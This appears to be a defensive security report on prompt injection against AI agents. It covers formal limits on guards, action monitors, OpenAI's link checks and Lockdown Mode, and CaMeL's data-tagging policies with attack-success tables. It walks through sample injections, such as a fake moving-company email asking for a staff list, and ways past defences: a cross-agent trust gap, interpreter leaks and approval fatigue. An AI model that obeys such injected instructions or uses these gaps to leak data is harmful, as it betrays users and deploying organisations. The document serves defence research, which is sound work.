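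It also gives no lower bound on a guard's average error. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of traffic and any tolerance, say 0.1%, some sound guard wrongly blocks less than that share of outputs. Some finite set of outputs makes up more than 99.9% of the traffic, and a guard can pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. This guard makes infinitely many errors, but they all fall on outputs that together make up less than 0.1% of the traffic. Building it requires knowing which outputs in the set are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can work this out for every set.

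A low average error is less comforting when attackers choose the inputs. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, a fraction σ of those succeed, and each success costs at least L, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × L

If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, the share of prompts that are attacks, α, is 0.0001. If its guard misses 5% of the attacks and every missed attack succeeds, the share of attacks that succeed, σ, is 0.05. At $10,000 per successful attack, the service loses at least $50,000 a day, or five cents per prompt, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic.

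Amer and colleagues therefore advise policymakers not to require that a system "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effect. A better rule would set an acceptable error rate for a given type of use and attacker. They also warn against assuming that excessive blocking is safe, because a guard may block a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

Neither group's work seems to have drawn a published rebuttal, though Amer and colleagues' report appeared only in November 2026. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, use proofs more constructively. They define the security of AI systems formally, as cryptographers do for encryption, and recommend splitting a system into parts whose security can be proved separately. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result about defences against prompt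 injection, but warns against concluding that defence is futile. Amer and colleagues discuss the cryptographic results and see them as complementary to their own, since an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A guard can easily enforce some rules while a program runs that it cannot enforce exactly by reading the program. Suppose a language model writes scripts for a company, and no script may delete a file from the payroll folder. A guard that reads a script in advance has to predict whether the script will ever delete such a file. The script might search for something and delete a file only if the search succeeds, and predicting whether it succeeds can be as hard as predicting whether a program stops.

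A monitor doesn't have to predict what the script will do, because it checks each action just before it happens. It stops the script if the next action would delete something in the payroll folder. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor prevents every forbidden action and never stops a script that has not attempted one. The guarantee requires a precise list of forbidden actions and a monitor that can detect and stop every action. It fails if the script can reach the files by a route that the monitor does not cover.

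The monitor is also a program that somebody has to check, but comparing each action with a list takes little code. Although no algorithm can check all programs, a person can prove that a particular small program is correct. Engineers have done this for much larger software, including an operating system kernel. For a rule like the one about payroll files, the regress of checkers can therefore end in a component that contains no machine learning.

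Monitors lose this advantage when the harm lies in the content of an action. A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on all email to addresses outside the company. But if the company allows outside email except when it reveals a trade secret, the monitor has to classify the text of each message before sending it, and so has the same problem as any other guard.

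## OpenAI's agent defences: limiting the damage when a filter misses

A company that cannot reliably recognise harmful messages can still limit what its software does after reading one. OpenAI takes this approach with its agents, which are language models that browse the web, read email and operate other software for a user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will deceive the agent and focuses on limiting the damage.

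### Why OpenAI doubts AI firewalls

Early injections openly ordered a model to drop its task, and models have become better at ignoring such orders. According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, in which an attacker uses a plausible story to get a person to cooperate. The post gives the example of a 2025 email that read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests.

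OpenAI uses "AI firewalling" to mean an intermediary that tries to sort an agent's inputs into attacks and ordinary text. It says these systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. To judge the email about the meeting, a guard would have to know whether the meeting took place and whether the company had approved the request, and it cannot determine either from the text alone.

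OpenAI does not report how many of these attacks any firewall caught, and the 50% figure describes ChatGPT's own resistance. In Munirathinam's tests, fixed patterns missed most attacks that looked like ordinary requests. It is unknown how much better a learned guard would do on OpenAI's examples.

OpenAI suggests treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to succeed, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would place on a human in the agent's position, and to build the same ones for the agent.

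The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering misleading, because scams exploit human inattention while injection exploits a technical flaw in the model. It also argues that OpenAI is shifting responsibility for that flaw to its users. This is a fair complaint about who should fix the flaw, but until someone does, the flaw is another reason to limit what the agent can do.

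### One email and the checks it meets

OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both, so blocking the sink stops the attack even if nobody has recognised the source.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's messages about an office move. One message, apparently from the moving company, contains a request for the assistant to send the staff list to a web address that nobody in the office has used.

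OpenAI's automated systems scan for injections, but this message reads like normal business, so it may well pass. The model's training is the next defence. OpenAI says most such attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses.

If the message deceives the model, the agent may try to open a link with the staff list written into the address. The website's owner could then read the list in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that lets the agent automatically load only addresses found in an index of public web addresses. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds the index, so an address containing this office's staff list will almost certainly be missing from it. The software then either tells the agent to try another way or shows the manager a warning.

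OpenAI had considered using a list of trusted websites instead. But many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route the data through one of them. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms.

The agent might instead try to email the list. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. The agent cannot skip this step if ordinary code triggers it, but if the model has only learned to ask, a message that deceives the model might also stop it from asking. Small applications that the agent builds inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent.

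The manager could also have switched on Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting, which the company launched for organisations in February and extended to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off agent mode and file downloads. The assistant could still read the message, but it would have far fewer ways to send the list anywhere.

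The link check and the sandbox do not assess whether the message is genuine. If the moving company really had set up a new page for staff lists, the link check would still stop the request until the manager approved it.

### CaMeL: code that tracks where data came from

CaMeL, introduced in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applies the same idea to every tool an agent uses. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the work is divided between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and plans the task but never reads outside content, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot use any tools.

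Suppose the manager now asks the assistant to send the staff list to the moving company, whose address is in its latest email. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
message = get_latest_email("moving company")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", message)
send_email(to=address, attachment=staff_list)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. An instruction hidden in the message cannot add a fourth line, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the message. In the earlier case, where the manager wanted only a summary, the program would have had no sending step.

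The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a different address. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in Willison's original proposal and addressed it by attaching tags, which they call capabilities, to every value in the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A computed value inherits the tags of the values it was computed from, so `address` carries the tag of an outside email.

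Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tool, its inputs and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the company directory. This address came from the message, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the manager to approve it.

### How many tasks still get done

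*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL's first version completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted version that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. CaMeL's success depends heavily on how well the model writes programs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its success rate on the travel tasks was 74.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

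*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without CaMeL on tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL's program was fixed in advance. If a task turns out to need another step partway through, an ordinary agent can take it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

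These runs used no data policies, so they don't show how much policy checks reduce task success. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the checks halves CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the way researchers usually make this comparison. Researchers count a task as failed when a policy blocks an action, but they let the unprotected agent take any action. In practice, many companies require a person to approve every important action by an unprotected agent. An agent with data tags needs approval only for actions that its policies cannot clear. In the paper's tests, even a basic tagging system cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

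Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured protection on office tasks that several agents worked on together. Each figure in the table comes from 949 attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent separately | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
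| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks in the third column all used a gap between agents. One agent put text from an outside source into its instructions to a second agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered task success on the equipment tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

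The table covers only fixed attacks, so it may understate CaMeL's value for GPT-5.5, where CaMeL appears to reduce useful work without improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large competition with adaptive attackers found successful injections against every leading model it tested. A customer who uses CaMeL with a strong model mainly gets protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

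Other designs try to reduce the loss in task performance. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of harmless tasks, while its own system completed 84.6% with one model, compared with 87.0% for the same agent without protection. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner has to include steps for every possible pop-up and error page without access to the screen, so the average program grew from about 52 lines to 213. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

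### Can anyone fix prompt injection itself?

If developers could train a model to separate instructions from data perfectly, most of these defences would be unnecessary. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the confusion in a language model.

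He therefore recommends safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers could use only the tools that the company would give to a stranger. He says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

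OpenAI largely agrees. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 the company acknowledged that prompt injection may never disappear completely, but was optimistic about reducing the risk over time.

### Why the regress can stop at a policy check

CaMeL's policy check only compares tags, whereas a second guard would have to interpret the attacker's words, as the first does. Even if the attacker rephrases the message, the address will still carry the tag of an outside email. The check is a small piece of ordinary code that a person can inspect, like the action monitor in Amer and colleagues' proof.

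CaMeL contains two language models, but neither decides whether the email is sent. An attacker may completely deceive the quarantined model and control the value it returns, but not the tag. The privileged model has more power, but it does not read the attacker's text. Lockdown Mode's limits also do not rely on AI systems that an attacker could subvert, which is why Willison (2026) praises it. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

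The argument depends on the attacker's text never reaching the privileged model. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the manager copies a paragraph from the message into her request, the privileged model will treat it as her instruction. The gap between cooperating agents was the same kind of failure.

It also depends on the code making the decision alone. If the software asks the manager to approve an unknown address, she makes the final decision, and a plausible story can deceive her too.

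### Where limits on actions fall short

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this as a drawback, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits he still struggles with the permission rules of Amazon's cloud service. Small mistakes can be serious. If a policy treats every address in the manager's contact list as trusted, and her email program adds each new sender to that list, an attacker can get a trusted address by emailing her once.

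Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL lets the privileged model correct some mistakes in its program before any tool runs. The software converts the program into a map of every path the program could take and checks the map against rules about the whole task. For example, a rule might require the incident response team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the model, which rewrites the program. The method sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops, and it cannot check whether the rules are sensible.

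OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train users to click through approval requests without thinking. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller propose asking for confirmation only when an action changes something, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible actions such as bank transfers.

Kolluri and colleagues reduce approval requests by letting the user approve a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can read the list once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten actions. In their tests, an agent that took its policies into account in this way when planning nearly halved the number of approvals in the best case. However, if the user overlooks a malicious task on the list, the agent will carry it out without asking again.

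The code that enforces the policies can have bugs. Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL. In one, the interpreter tags a variable as secret only if the program changes it. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" if the bank balance is low. Otherwise the variable stays "rich" and is never tagged as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Each run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough runs can reveal all of it.

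Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that data cannot escape the tracking. An agent running on it resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks. The proofs cover how the interpreter handles tags, but a person still has to choose tags and policies that suit the task.

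Foerster and colleagues found that deceptive content on a screen can steer an agent down a wrong but permitted path through a correct program. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious website.

Limits on actions help least when the answer itself is harmful. In David C's example of the CV with a hidden instruction, the recruiter's model only returns a score, so there is no suspicious action to block. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong when the mode is on. These checks also wouldn't stop a user who asks for help with a weapon, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to do.

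### What filters still contribute

Willison rejects filters as a defence against injection because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". An attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that the filter misses and use them repeatedly. This is a strong objection to relying on a filter alone. It is weaker when the filter is backed by a policy check in code, because an attack that gets past the filter still has to get past the check.

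A filter also makes the later checks work better. Suppose injected messages would cause 50 approval requests a month, and a filter removes 80% of those messages. The user then sees 10 malicious requests instead of 50, and has fewer chances to approve one by mistake. Legitimate work may produce many more requests than that, and the filter does not reduce those.

Filters can also alert staff before an agent has tried to act. David C advises operators to log inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may expose the attacker. A blocked tool call is one such clue, but a flagged message comes earlier and shows staff the attacker's text.

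Finally, classifiers can judge content that nobody can write an exact rule for. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells the user. For example, a summary might repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the user might follow it. They recommend screening both the user's request and the agent's output with learned detectors, though they do not test the combination.

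OpenAI has kept its classifiers. Its public guide to prompt injection lists systems that OpenAI says "continuously scan for and block" attempts, alongside training, link checks and confirmations. The company relies more heavily on classifiers for harmful requests by users. In a September 2026 post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI describes combining trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and later detection of abuse. It had already added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations to detect misuse for cyberattacks.
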